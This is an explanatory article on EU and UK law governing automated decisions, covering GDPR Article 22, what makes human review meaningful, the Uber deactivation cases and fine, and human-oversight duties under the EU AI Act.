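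The UK rules remain stricter for sensitive data. The ICO lists conditions based on explicit consent, a contract, and a law that requires or authorises the decision. Article 22D lets ministers make regulations about what counts as meaningful human involvement or a significant effect, so they can change which decisions the rules cover without a new act of Parliament.

The ICO's draft, published on 31 March 2026, defines a decision as "a conclusion or outcome, reached after consideration or analysis", according to the law firm Slaughter and May. The rules would cover a system that evaluates a person, for example to check whether they are eligible to rent a property, but not one that only applies a preset rule, such as accepting some payment cards and rejecting others.

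Under this distinction, an agency might argue that the software that refused the woman with the funeral money took no decision about her, because it applied a limit set by people. The software probably did take a decision, because it assessed her finances to see whether she qualified, much as a letting agent's software would. But the payment-card example leaves room for the agency's argument, which would be harder to make under the EU's wording.

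The guidance has less force than the forthcoming statutory code. According to Arnold & Porter's *The UK ICO’s New Statutory Duty to Produce an AI Code of Practice* (2026), regulations in force since 12 May 2026 require the Information Commissioner to prepare a code on AI and automated decisions. Courts will have to take the code into account where relevant, as will the ICO when enforcing the law. In August 2026, Arnold & Porter expected the final guidance that summer but did not expect the code to take effect until 2027. The articles already apply, and the maximum fine for breaking data-protection law is £17.5 million or 4 per cent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

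### The proposal to rewrite Article 22

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments meant to simplify the EU's digital laws. It would have replaced the first two paragraphs of Article 22. The new text, which the Council of the EU's *Presidency compromise text on Omnibus VII* (2026) reproduces, omits the current reference to a right. Under this text, a significant decision "may be based solely on automated processing" only in the three situations that are now exceptions.

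Under the CJEU's interpretation, a ban with three exceptions has the same effect as a permission limited to three situations. The important change was to the contract exception, which an organisation could have used "regardless of whether the decision could be taken otherwise than by solely automated means".

The present wording may not cover the Dublin lender. Loan officers decided on loans long before software could, so a strict judge could say that automation is never necessary for a loan contract. The exception would then cover almost no lending, which is probably not what lawmakers intended. The Commission's answer was that the decision must be necessary for the contract, but the automation need not be. Since no one can get a loan without a decision to lend, the exception would then cover nearly all lending.

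Itxaso Domínguez de Olazábal, of the digital-rights network EDRi, objects to this in an article by Vorniceanu (2026), in *The Digital Omnibus and EU data governance*. If necessity depends on how a company has designed its service, she argues, a company can justify automation by building a business that depends on it. The proposal contained one restraint, a recital under which an organisation should use the least intrusive of several equally effective automated methods. The recital did not require the organisation to consider whether a person should decide instead. The Commission left the other paragraphs of Article 22 unchanged, so a refused applicant would have kept the right to human intervention, and the limit on sensitive data would have stayed.

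The change met early resistance among member states, whose governments negotiate in the Council. EDRi's *The Digital Omnibus* (2026) reported in March that the first Council compromise, dated 20 February, no longer contained the change. Agreement on the rest of the package took longer. Il Sole 24 Ore's *EU regulations* reports that the member states' ambassadors took a later version off their agenda and left it for the Irish presidency of the Council.

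The Council agreed its position on 21 October 2026. Rudl (2026) reports in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* that Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against it. *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* (White) and *Two-Minute Recap Data Protection Law Matters Around The Globe* (Gen Temizer Erdogan Girgin, 2026) summarise several changes to the GDPR, but none to Article 22. That suggests the February deletion survived, though the summaries may be incomplete.

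The European Parliament has yet to adopt its own position, which Rudl says is due in February 2027. Negotiations with the Council can start only after it does. Parliament is considering more than 1,000 amendments on the GDPR and online privacy, according to *Ranking*, by the privacy campaign group noyb. The Commission's version of Article 22 could therefore still return. For now, Article 22 remains in force as adopted in 2016.

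### What counts as significant

A refused loan is the clearest example of a significant effect, because recital 71 names it. The CJEU found a significant effect on OQ without considering how much she had wanted to borrow. Taken literally, this approach would also cover a shop's refusal to let a customer pay for a €30 shirt in instalments. That refusal hardly seems as serious as a legal effect, unless perhaps the customer has no other way to buy clothes for a job interview.

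According to Slaughter and May, the ICO's draft guidance treats significance as dependent on context, so a decision may be significant for a child or a vulnerable person and trivial for somebody else. An organisation that can't confidently identify the people at risk should give everyone the safeguards. This protects people whose difficulties the organisation doesn't know about. However, it also gives a company that wants to avoid the safeguards a reason to collect more data about who is poor or ill, although data-protection law is meant to limit such collection.

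Whether Article 22 covers a personalised price depends partly on how the price is set and how much it affects the customer. An airline's software makes a decision about a passenger if it raises her fare because her searches suggest that she has to travel, but not if it raises everyone's fare as the seats fill up. Slaughter and May report that the ICO's draft gives dynamic pricing and discriminatory offers as examples of decisions that may affect people's choices. An extra €5 on a pair of shoes would rarely be significant, but an extra €700 a year on car insurance could be for a care worker who would lose her job without a car. A high enough price can also have the same effect as a refusal. If the lender offered its 12 per cent applicant a loan at an interest rate he could never pay, it would be strange if Article 22 protected him from a refusal but not from that offer.

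Recommended content is harder to classify because its effect builds up over time. The ICO's draft mentions recommendations that nudge teenagers towards content promoting unhealthy eating. If each video counts as a separate decision, any one of them is unlikely to be significant, but a decision to show a 14-year-old girl hundreds of them over a year may well be. Neither the EU nor the UK wording settles how to divide a stream of small outputs into decisions. The CJEU's broad concept of a decision favours assessing the outputs together, and there is a practical reason to do so, since a company could otherwise escape the rules by causing harm in small enough steps.

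But the safeguards suit a refused loan much better than a feed, because a reviewer can reopen a loan file, while a teenager would have to notice how the software was affecting her before she could contest it. Recital 71 instead states that solely automated decisions with significant effects "should not concern a child". If a court followed it and treated the year's recommendations as one decision, offering a review would not be enough, and the platform would have to change what the software recommends to children or put a person in charge of those recommendations.

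The last case is an early screening step. An employer receives 1,000 applications, software removes 900, and a recruiter carefully reads the remaining 100. The hiring process involves a person, but nobody considered the 900. Binns and Veale (2021) call such processes multi-stage profiling in *Is That Your Final Decision?* and point out that software may decide alone about some people while others in the same process get proper human attention. Automation at an early stage can also rule out an outcome that a person would have chosen later. The sensible way to apply Article 22 is to ask whether a person or software decided about each applicant, and software alone decided about the 900.

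Recital 71 lists e-recruiting as an example of a decision with significant effects, and does not limit the example to applicants with a good chance of being hired. An employer could still argue that removal did the 900 applicants little harm, because with 1,000 applicants for one job the average chance was 0.1 per cent and most of them would have been rejected anyway. Binns and Veale raise the underlying question of whether significance depends on what a stage could do to someone or on what it actually did. If the employer's argument were accepted, each rejection would matter less as more people applied, and a very popular employer could reject applicants by software without any safeguards.

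Software can have the same effect without removing anybody. Suppose it ranks all 1,000 applicants, and the recruiter reads from the top until she has ten people to interview, usually before she reaches number 80. The applicant ranked 600th is formally still under consideration, but nobody will open his file. Under the reasoning in SCHUFA, his rank would count as a decision, because a low rank almost always leads to no interview, just as a low score led to no loan. The situation closely resembles SCHUFA if an outside company supplies the ranking. If the employer runs the software itself, the same uncertainty applies as for in-house scores, though the employer would struggle to identify a person who had decided about him.

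Arnold & Porter report that the ICO examined automated recruitment tools and found that many employers using them were probably taking solely automated decisions without adequately telling candidates. Several employers were unaware that they were taking such decisions or did not acknowledge it.

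## What makes human involvement meaningful

Most of the employers in the ICO's recruitment review believed people were making their hiring decisions. The ICO's *Meaningful human involvement*, part of its 2026 findings, describes the usual arrangement, in which a tool scored each candidate and a hiring manager looked at the scores on a dashboard and picked who went on to the next stage. But a manager could click to reject someone without considering whether the score was right, and the ICO counts that as a solely automated decision.

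Article 22 of the EU's GDPR covers decisions based "solely" on automated processing but does not say what a person must do for a decision to fall outside it. European data-protection authorities explained this in guidelines last revised in 2018, which the Spanish regulator, the AEPD, quotes in *Evaluating human intervention in automated decisions*. Oversight must be more than "just a token gesture", and the person must have the authority and competence to change the decision and must consider all the relevant data. The UK has since put the idea into statute, under which a decision is solely automated if "there is no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision".

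### The parts of the test

Suppose the lender from the earlier example has a loan officer review every refusal before it goes out. For her review to be meaningful, she first needs the authority to change the outcome. The AEPD contrasts this with a prison officer handling a parole request. The file includes an algorithm's prediction that the inmate will reoffend, but the officer cannot change the prediction or the judge's decision and only has to carry out that decision.

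An employer can give a reviewer formal authority but discourage her from using it. The AEPD mentions organisations that have spent so much on a system that nobody wants to question it, that limit how many decisions a reviewer may dispute, or that leave her worse off for disputing them. *Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025), a consultation draft from the Dutch data-protection authority, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, gives the example of a firm that assesses claims for insurers. The firm tells its human assessors and the designers of its algorithm not to decide in the policyholder's favour too often.

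The reviewer also needs to be competent, which means understanding both the kind of decision and the system's limits. For an automated diagnosis, the AEPD would want a health professional in the relevant specialty. Even an expert may find it hard to challenge a numerical score. In another of the Dutch examples, an algorithm gives an applicant 9 for leadership based on his cover letter. The assessor has interviewed him and disagrees, but she starts to doubt herself because her impression is harder to explain than the algorithm's score.

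An assessor often needs information that the system didn't use. An algorithm might report an unusually large amount as suspected fraud when a person would see a misplaced comma. It might also mark a warehouse worker as an underperformer for clocking in late on a day when he was at the dentist. The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens concludes that if assessors have no room to judge which information is relevant, the decision may still count as solely automated. But it doesn't want them to collect everything, because further questions can be intrusive and the law restricts the use of sensitive data.

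A reviewer also needs time. The AEPD imagines someone who must check 100 reports a day, each 100 pages long, which comes to about 21 pages a minute over eight hours. Even a well-qualified and fully authorised person would be unable to do this job.

Finally, she has to use these advantages before the decision takes effect. The ICO asks whether a person can influence the decision before the organisation applies it, or merely applies the system's result without considering whether it was appropriate. People who design a scoring model and set its weights don't count, because they finish long before anyone submits an application and can't change a particular result. A decision can also take effect too quickly for anyone to review it. If software stops someone from boarding a flight, the plane may leave before an employee can look at the case.

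A failure on any of these points can make the involvement a token gesture. Neither the ICO nor the AEPD sets a minimum rate of disagreement. That seems sensible, since an officer who examines each file properly may agree with a good model 98 times in 100. But the AEPD warns that reviewers who almost never question the system may be biased towards authority. An organisation with such reviewers would need other evidence that they had considered the cases.

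### Effective oversight is a different standard

Philosophers and computer scientists have developed a similar list for the broader question of when a person who oversees a system reduces its risks. Sterz and colleagues (2024) argue in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* that she does so if and only if she meets four conditions.

An effective human reviewer needs causal power, meaning that she can influence the system in ways that matter to her task. She also needs epistemic access, meaning that she knows enough about the situation, the system, the ways she could intervene and their effects. She needs self-control so that she can act autonomously and keep her attention on the task. Her intentions must also fit her role, because a reviewer unwilling to make the effort would not be effective even if she met the other three conditions.

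Authority corresponds roughly to causal power, while competence and information correspond to epistemic access. Time matters for epistemic access and probably also for self-control. An officer may start the morning with everything she needs but, after six hours of nearly identical refusals, no longer be taking the cases in. Sterz and colleagues suggest that people often need self-control before they can have causal power or epistemic access. In their extreme example, a seizure may deprive an overseer of all three.

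Fitting intentions are the hardest condition to secure. An insurance assessor who follows an instruction to favour the insurer knows what she is doing and has the power to do otherwise, but lacks fitting intentions. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) recommends stimulating tasks and real autonomy, partly because satisfying work may encourage the right intentions. It accepts that design may not stop someone who has a conflicting interest.

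The legal test and these four conditions can give different results. A loan officer who reads every file carefully but refuses seasonal workers out of prejudice is a bad overseer, but her decisions are not solely automated because she made them herself. A supervisor who halts the software when refusals suddenly double may greatly reduce its risks, but the refusals sent before she acted were still solely automated because she considered no individual application.

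Sterz and colleagues add that the knowledge and power someone needs depend on the context. This seems true of the legal test too. Checking that a bank balance is over €10,000 requires much less of both than judging whether a candidate would make a good teacher.

### Green, amber and red candidates

In an ICO case study, a hiring manager can see each candidate's answers and overall score, shown as red, amber or green. She has been trained to review all the scores, but she concentrates on the green candidates, looks at some of the amber ones, and only glances at the red ones before rejecting them. The ICO says she has rubber-stamped the red rejections, which are therefore solely automated.

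A manager might work like this to save time. Suppose 200 people apply, and the tool marks 30 green, 50 amber and 120 red. Spending ten minutes on each application would take more than 33 hours. If she instead spends ten minutes on each green candidate and five seconds on each red one, the green group takes five hours and the red group takes ten minutes.

Her authority and competence are the same for all 200 candidates, and everyone's answers are on her screen, but she doesn't consider the red ones. Meaningful involvement therefore has to be assessed for each decision, and neither her job description nor the employer's written procedure can settle it. The process is solely automated for the red candidates but not for the green candidates whose answers she weighs up. Two amber candidates with identical scores could even have different legal protection if she read one application and rejected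 the other unread, and neither would know which had happened to them.

The ICO frequently saw evidence that managers were unlikely to review the scores or answers of low-scoring candidates. Employers could not consistently show how they had reduced the risk of managers relying too heavily on scores when there were many applications. The ICO also cites a survey of 1,000 UK recruitment and HR professionals by Zinc, a background-checking company, in which 37 per cent said they automated rejections entirely.

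A glance might be enough in some cases. If a candidate for a lorry-driving job has a red score only because they have no licence, a manager can confirm this in a few seconds and there is little else to consider. The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens similarly thinks an algorithm is suitable for checking a minimum number of years' experience, but that judging the quality of a cover letter generally needs a human reader. The "fit" scores the ICO examined were more like the cover letter, since they rated qualities such as adaptability and resourcefulness.

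The ICO gives employers two ways to comply. They can meaningfully involve a person in the decision about every candidate, for example by having a recruiter go through all the scores, answers and CVs. Or they can accept that the software decides and provide the legal safeguards. In the invented example, if ten of the 120 red candidates asked for a review, the second option would take the manager less than two hours, compared with 20 hours to read all 120. Many British employers will probably prefer the second option, but an employer in the EU could choose it only if an exception to Article 22 applied.

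### Uber's fraud team in the Amsterdam courts

Courts have had to decide whether a human review was genuine when only the company's own staff had seen it. Several drivers whose accounts Uber deactivated for alleged fraud argued that software had made the decision. Uber replied that its software only produced a fraud signal, which a specialised team then investigated using internal protocols and its own experience. It said two employees had to agree before it deactivated an account. De Clercq's *Amsterdam District Court rules on automated decision making Uber* reports that the district court accepted this explanation and found meaningful human intervention.

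The Amsterdam Court of Appeal reversed that finding on 4 April 2023. According to WageIndicator's summary of the judgment, *April 2023*, the drivers had lost a significant part of their income and nobody had spoken to them personally. The barristers' chambers Fountain Court quotes the court's conclusion that the reviews were "not… much more than a purely symbolic act". The decisions were therefore solely automated, so Article 22 and the drivers' rights to an explanation applied.

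On paper, Uber's procedure was good. It provided for specialists, an investigation and a second opinion, and either employee could prevent a deactivation by disagreeing. Both courts considered whether the review was meaningful. The district court relied on Uber's description of its procedure, but the appeal court was not satisfied that the review had been meaningful in these cases. Its ruling does not establish what the team did in other cases. A company that relies on human review would be wise to record what the reviewer looked at and why she agreed, since a list of who took part would not show how she reviewed the case.

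### The €825 million fine

The second case began when 171 French drivers reported their treatment to the Ligue des droits de l'Homme, a human rights organisation, which complained to the French data-protection authority in 2020. The Dutch authority handled the complaint because Uber's European headquarters is in the Netherlands. In August 2026 it fined Uber €824,990,000, the second-largest GDPR penalty so far. The decision is dated 17 August, according to Reuters' *Exclusive-Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*, and the authority announced it four days later.

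The EDPB's official summary, *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*, covers events between 2018 and 2022. The Dutch authority found that Uber's systems temporarily deactivated drivers for suspected fraud or low customer ratings, and permanently deactivated those whose ratings stayed low. Reuters reports that the signs of fraud included taking unnecessary detours to raise the fare and accepting trips without intending to complete them.

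The CNIL, the French authority that cooperated in the investigation, explains in *Automated decisions* (2026) that Uber's decisions to block drivers' accounts were automated because no person took part in them. They affected drivers significantly because a driver with a blocked account cannot earn anything through Uber. The Dutch authority therefore found a breach of Article 22 and of the duty under Article 13 to inform drivers about automated decisions. Its deputy chair, Monique Verdier, said in a statement quoted in PPC Land's *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking* (2026): "These decisions should have been looked at first by a human being."

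The authority could have fined Uber up to 4 per cent of its worldwide turnover. PPC Land puts that turnover for 2025 at about €44.5 billion, so the fine was about 1.85 per cent of it.

Uber disputes some of the facts. It told Reuters that it had never automated permanent deactivations, that suspensions for suspected fraud were usually brief, and that the fine was disproportionate because it had deactivated only 126 drivers in Europe for low ratings in 2021. That figure covers one year and leaves out temporary suspensions for suspected fraud, so it doesn't show how many drivers the systems affected. If Uber is right about permanent deactivations, more of the case will depend on whether a brief suspension is significant, since losing an hour's work on a quiet morning is much less serious than losing a week's income.

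Uber also says the practices ended years ago. It stopped the fraud procedure in 2021 and ratings-based deactivations in 2022, according to Nairametrics' *Uber hit with $966 million fine over automated driver suspensions* (2026). The company has appealed the fine. The EDPB noted in October that there was no final judicial decision, and in November the law firm Mills & Reeve still described the fine as under appeal.

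The 2023 appeal court judgment clarifies the boundary between token and meaningful review more than the Dutch authority's fine does. Uber pointed the court to a team of people, whose role the court found symbolic, whereas the Dutch authority found no human involvement to evaluate.

A newer claim concerns decisions that Uber makes far more often. Rechtspraak's *Stichting WIE International v Uber BV en Uber Technologies Inc*, a collective claim on the Dutch judiciary's website, alleges that Uber also breaches Article 22 when software sets a driver's pay for each trip and chooses which driver to offer it to. No court has upheld these allegations. If one does, it will have to explain how a human could be meaningfully involved in a decision that software makes within seconds.

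### Asking for a review afterwards

Where the law allows software to make a decision alone, the rights to obtain human intervention, express one's view and contest the decision each add a different protection.

For the woman whose benefit the software refused, human intervention means that an official looks at her case. She expresses her view by telling the official that, say, €8,000 of the balance belongs to her neighbours' funeral collection. She contests the refusal by asking the official to reconsider it and, if she is right, to replace it. If the agency let her type an explanation into a box and then ran the same software again, it would be giving her at most the right to express her view.

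The official who reviews the case needs much the same things as one who checks decisions in advance. The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens wrote its draft mainly about involvement before a decision, but considers its components relevant to reviews on request too. By the time of such a review, however, the harm may already have begun. A suspended driver keeps losing income until someone reads his objection, so a careful review that takes three weeks may be of limited use to him.

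Mills & Reeve's *€825m Fine For Uber Shines Spotlight On Automated Decision Making* (2026) concludes that a person must remain available when someone thinks automation has produced an unfair result. This advice fits the UK's looser rules better than the EU's, where it is too generous to companies. In the EU, if no exception applies, a later review does not make the original decision lawful, and Verdier complained that a person should have looked first.

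Review on request also depends on people knowing they can ask for it. According to PPC Land, the Dutch authority's survey found that nearly two in five residents of the Netherlands did not know they had a right to human intervention.

### Why contesting needs an explanation

Suppose a platform suspends a driver and tells him only that it suspects fraud. He can deny it, but he doesn't know which trips to explain. If the platform says that he took a long route on three evenings in May, he can show that the main road was closed. The Dutch authority's spokesman made a similar point to Newman (2026) in *Uber fined €825m by Dutch privacy watchdog over driver-account deactivations*, saying that drivers could not properly understand and challenge the deactivations because Uber had told them too little about the reasons.

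The CJEU connected the two rights in *CK v Magistrat der Stadt Wien* (2025), usually called Dun & Bradstreet Austria. A mobile phone company had refused CK a contract costing €10 a month because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet, a credit-information company, indicated that she was not creditworthy enough. The court held that her Article 15 right to information about the logic of the decision includes an explanation of the procedure and principles that Dun & Bradstreet had actually applied to her data to reach the result. The court reasoned that she could not effectively give her view or contest the decision without that explanation.

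The explanation has to be concise and intelligible. A complex formula or a detailed description of every step in the calculation is not enough. The court suggested that a company might instead tell the person how much different data about her would have changed the result.

An explanation like that could help the applicant who scored 12 per cent. If the lender told him that he would have scored 9 per cent with an income €300 a month higher, he might notice that the lender had left out his second job, and send his payslips. But if the problem was somebody else's debt in his credit bureau record, an explanation that mentioned only income would be useless to him. The choice of which changes to describe therefore matters, and the applicant may also need a copy of the data, which Article 15 lets him request.

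Companies often answer that an explanation would reveal trade secrets. In the CJEU's view, a company that makes this claim must give the disputed information to the data-protection authority or court, which weighs both sides' interests and decides how much the person may see. National law cannot rule out access whenever a trade secret is at stake. The Amsterdam Court of Appeal had already ruled that Uber could not use trade secrets to withhold information needed to explain its decisions, according to Eurofound's *Amsterdam Court of Appeal rules Uber violated data protection rights* (2023). In three judgments that day on Uber and Ola, another ride-hailing company, the court largely granted the drivers' requests for information about the algorithms, as Metikoš (2023) notes in *Leg het me nog één keer uit*.

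Two drivers, from the UK and Portugal, won the right to an explanation of Uber's decisions to dismiss them, but the company did not immediately provide an adequate one. In October 2023 the district court ordered Uber to pay €584,000 for this failure, plus €4,000 for each additional day it continued, according to *Uber ordered to pay €584,000 in penalties for failure to comply*, an account by the drivers' union ADCU.

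In April 2026 the Dutch authority opened a consultation on a 31-page draft about the right to an explanation. PPC Land reports that the draft covers the boundary between general and specific explanations, and how far trade secrets can limit them. A lender gives a general explanation if it tells every applicant that income and past debts affect the score. The applicant with the second job could read that on the lender's website and still not know why the lender had refused him.

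### Humanwashing

Critics use the word "humanwashing" for adding a nominal reviewer to an automated process so that it looks like human decision-making. Such a reviewer does nothing for an applicant who is refused a loan. If the law still counts the reviewer as meaningful human involvement, the refusal falls outside Article 22 of the GDPR, and the applicant loses the article's rights to contest it and have a person reconsider it. A lender could then avoid its duties under the article by paying someone to click "confirm" on 2,000 decisions a day.

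Under the regulators' 2018 guidelines, as the AEPD quotes them, an organisation cannot avoid Article 22 by "fabricating human involvement". If someone routinely applies automatically generated profiles without any real influence on the result, the decision is still solely automated. Under the guidelines, organisations should also record how far people are involved in the decision, and at what stage, as part of the impact assessment they carry out for risky uses of personal data.

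This answers the objection in law but is harder to enforce, because a rejected applicant cannot see how long anyone looked at his file. It took a regulator to discover what hiring managers were doing with red scores, and the French drivers who complained about Uber in 2020 waited six years for a decision that is now under appeal. An organisation that uses a human reviewer in name only has a fair chance of never being found out, unless it has to prove that the reviewer did something.

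The reply also does not help someone whose case a person reviewed badly. Suppose a loan officer with full authority spends fifteen minutes on an application, overlooks a payslip and refuses the loan. Her review was genuine, so Article 22 does not apply to her refusal. The applicant can still see and correct his data, and if a credit agency's score played a decisive part, he has rights against the agency. But Article 22 gives him no right to make the lender reconsider, as it would have if the lender's software had lawfully refused him without human involvement.

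The ICO says meaningful human involvement "can work as its own safeguard". For this applicant, that would be true only if officers like her noticed mistakes often enough to make up for the right of challenge he has lost.

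## Human oversight in the EU AI Act and the Platform Work Directive

The EU's AI Act, a 2024 regulation modelled on product-safety law, makes human oversight a condition of selling or using a high-risk AI system. The provider, which develops the system and puts it on the market, must design it so that people can oversee it effectively. The deployer, which uses the system, must appoint suitable people to oversee it. A lender that builds and uses its own credit-scoring model is both. In July 2026 the EU postponed these duties until at least December 2027.

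### Which systems are high-risk

The European Commission's *Article 6*, the online text of the classification rule, sets out two ways for a system to be high-risk. The first covers AI in products such as medical devices, if product law requires an outside body to check them. The second covers the uses listed in Annex III of the act, which according to the National Law Review include employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure. The list also includes decisions on public benefits.

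The AI Act probably does not cover the software that refused the woman with the funeral money, because the act's preamble excludes systems that only carry out rules written by people. If so, she would have rights under the GDPR, which covers simple software, but none under the AI Act. It is less clear whether the act covers benefits agency software that combines hundreds of rules. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, which amended the act in July 2026, includes "expert and knowledge-based systems" in a list of AI technologies.

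Adding a human reviewer does not take a system out of the high-risk category. The Commission reads the rule this way in *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) because a reviewer doesn't change what the system is for, according to Mondaq's *EU AI Act Commission draft guidelines on classification of high-risk AI systems*. A credit-scoring model is therefore high-risk even if a loan officer studies every file, although Article 22 of the GDPR would not apply to her decisions.

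### A tool that only ranks files

Article 6(3) exempts an Annex III system that poses no significant risk of harm, for instance because it does not materially influence the outcome of a decision. The system must also meet one of four conditions:

- it performs a narrow procedural task;
- it improves something a person has already finished;
- it detects patterns in past decisions, or departures from them, without replacing or influencing the earlier human assessment unless a person properly reviews it;
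- it prepares for an assessment that someone else will make.

Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high risk AI system* (2026) notes that the Commission seems to allow no general exemption for low-risk systems that meet none of these conditions. An Annex III system that profiles people is always high-risk.

In the earlier example, software ranks 1,000 job applicants for a recruiter who rarely gets as far as number 80. Its provider might call the ranking preparatory, since the recruiter chooses whom to interview and can open any file. But the ranking largely determines which files she opens. DLA Piper's *EU Commission publishes draft guidelines on high-risk AI* explains that a tool may be high-risk if it heavily influences which candidates advance, even where a recruiter is formally responsible. The provider's argument would probably fail even if she read all 1,000 applications, because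 scoring people on how well they would do a job is profiling.

The case for exempting other ranking tools is stronger. A benefits agency might use AI to find the date on each scanned claim and put the oldest first. The law firm Freshfields lists turning unstructured data into structured data as an example of a narrow procedural task. The tool does not evaluate anyone, and it should qualify for the exemption if officials read every claim.

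If the tool moves claims that seem to lack documents to the bottom of the pile, it still sorts papers rather than people, and the official may eventually reach the same decision. But waiting three months for money harms a claimant even if she finally gets it. Article 6(3) mentions influence on the outcome as only one consideration in whether a system poses a significant risk, so the provider should have to consider the delay as well. The tool has done more than prepare the decision if nobody reads the last file in time to help the claimant.

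A provider can't necessarily avoid the rules by dividing a ranking tool into smaller parts, either. Freshfields reports that a component may remain outside the rules only if it is genuinely separable and does not contribute to the high-risk purpose. Addleshaw Goddard's *EU AI Act draft Commission guidelines classification high risk AI systems* adds that the Commission wants authorities to interpret the exemptions narrowly.

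Even so, the provider makes the first judgement about its own product. It must document its reasons, register the system in an EU database and show its assessment to the authorities if they ask. The July amendment shortened the registration form but kept the duty to register. An overly lenient self-assessment may go unnoticed for a long time, since job applicants have little reason to suspect that the provider made one.

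### What an overseer must be able to do

The European Commission's *Article 14* sets out the requirements for oversight. The provider can build safeguards into the system or specify measures for the deployer to take, and these must suit the system's risks, autonomy and context. The provider must also supply the system in a way that enables its overseers to do five things, as far as is appropriate and proportionate.

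Suppose the lender buys its scoring model from a software company, and a supervisor oversees it. She must be able to understand the model's abilities and limits well enough to notice problems, such as poor predictions for seasonal workers. She must also be able to remain aware of automation bias and interpret the output correctly, so that she reads a score of 12 per cent as an estimate rather than a finding that the applicant won't pay. She must be able to ignore the score or reverse the result in any case, and to stop the system with a button or a similar procedure that brings it to a safe state.

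For the lender, a safe state might mean that applications wait until an officer can read them. Stopping a benefits agency's software could stop payments that people need for rent, so the agency's safe state might be to continue existing payments until officials can take over.

Article 14 does not generally require a human in the loop. The supervisor must be able to reverse a refusal, but she does not have to see it before the lender sends it, or at all. The lender could still comply with Article 14 if the software refused 10,000 applicants while she watched a dashboard. The lender would then need an exception under Article 22 of the GDPR, because the AI Act leaves data-protection law in place.

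It is also difficult to establish whether oversight is effective. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) points out that there are no clear standards for judging this, or for deciding whether an overseer recognises automation bias or understands the system's limits well enough. An inspector can test the stop button and ask the overseer to explain automation bias, but someone who explains it well may still approve a wrong score later. A better test would be to place known errors among the files and count how many the overseer finds, though Article 14 sets no minimum.

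The supervisor can reverse a refusal or stop the model, but the act does not entitle her to change the 10 per cent cut-off or to make the software optimise for something other than profit.

### Two people for a face match

Article 14 has a stricter rule for remote biometric identification (recognising people at a distance, usually by comparing faces on camera with a database), which requires humans in the loop. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it.

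The word "separately" affects how many errors two checkers catch. Suppose a system wrongly matches 100 passers-by with people on a list, and each checker misses one false match in five. About four false matches get through if the checkers judge independently, but 20 do if the second always agrees with the first. The real figure would probably be between these, because the same resemblance in a blurred picture can mislead both checkers. Uber, too, said that two employees had to agree before it deactivated a driver, but the Amsterdam Court of Appeal found its review symbolic.

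The rule does not apply to law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where two checks would be disproportionate under EU or national law. A wrong match by the police can lead to an arrest, so this exception may remove the second check where a mistake would do most harm. When the police use such systems on recorded footage, the European Commission's *Article 26* still bars them from relying solely on the system's output for a decision that has adverse legal effects on someone.

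### Duties of the organisation using the system

Article 26 of the AI Act requires deployers to assign oversight to people who have the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Time is missing from this list, although "support" could reasonably include it. The act sets no limit on how many files one person may oversee and leaves deployers free to organise their own resources. A regulator could still argue that a supervisor responsible for 2,000 decisions a day lacks support.

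Deployers must also follow the provider's instructions, monitor the system and make sure that any input data they control is relevant and sufficiently representative. If a deployer has reason to think that using the system as instructed may present a risk, as defined in the act, the deployer must tell the provider and the authorities and suspend use. Banks can satisfy the monitoring duty by following the governance rules in financial law. This avoids duplication, but those rules exist largely to keep banks sound, and a model that unfairly refuses good borrowers may never threaten a bank's soundness.

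Deployers must keep any system logs they control for at least six months, which may be too short. The French drivers who complained about Uber in 2020 waited six years for a decision. A company that kept its logs only for the minimum period could have deleted the evidence long before then, unless another law required it to keep them.

Deployers of Annex III systems must also tell people when a system makes or helps make decisions about them. Employers must inform affected workers and their representatives before using a high-risk system at work.

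### An explanation when a person decided

Article 86 of the AI Act gives people a right to an explanation even if a human made the decision. It applies when a deployer uses the output of an Annex III system, other than one for critical infrastructure, to reach a decision. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects, and the person must believe it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. The deployer must then clearly explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision.

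The right applies only where EU law does not already provide one, so it matters most when Article 22 of the GDPR does not apply. One example is the case of the loan applicant whose officer spent fifteen minutes on his file but overlooked a payslip. If the lender explained that the officer had relied on his score and his low income, he might realise that she had missed the payslip.

But Article 86 does not oblige the lender to reconsider. Eduverse's *Artificial Intelligence Act (Regulation (EU) 2024/1689)* notes that people may also complain to a market surveillance authority, a regulator that enforces the act. For most of the duties described here, a breach can bring a fine of up to €15 million or 3 per cent of a company's worldwide turnover. The threat of a fine might persuade the lender to improve its process, but it would not get the applicant his loan.

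### Systems that keep learning

Article 15(4) of the AI Act addresses what a system learns from many decisions, unlike the rules on overriding and explaining single ones. It applies to high-risk systems that continue to learn after release. According to the copy published by DATUREX, a German data-protection firm, providers must develop these systems to eliminate or reduce as far as possible the risk that "possibly biased outputs" influence later inputs, and must take suitable measures against any such feedback loops.

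If the lender's model retrains every night but has no repayment data from seasonal workers because it keeps rejecting them, the provider would have to address this in the design, even if no applicant complained. This is an advantage over human review, because an officer who reads one seasonal worker's file cannot see that the model lacks repayment data for the whole group.

However, the provision leaves out several kinds of feedback loop. A model that stays fixed after release does not continue to learn, but the lender may replace it every year with one trained on the results of the old model's decisions. The same error can then carry over from one model to the next, though more slowly. Article 10 partly fills this gap by requiring providers to check their training data for harmful biases, especially where a system's outputs influence its later inputs.

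Systems that are not high-risk fall outside both provisions. Such a system might show a teenager more dieting videos because she watched the last ones, or raise an online shop's prices for customers who paid more before. The July amendment allows the companies behind these systems to use sensitive data, under strict conditions, to look for such biases, but states that they are not obliged to do so.

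The word "biased" may exclude other feedback loops. Suppose the lender's software learns from each night's results that people who apply after midnight accept higher interest rates, and keeps raising their rates. The software may be predicting their behaviour accurately and earning the lender more profit, as intended. A court could call this bias if the word covers any systematic disadvantage, but not if it means only error or discrimination.

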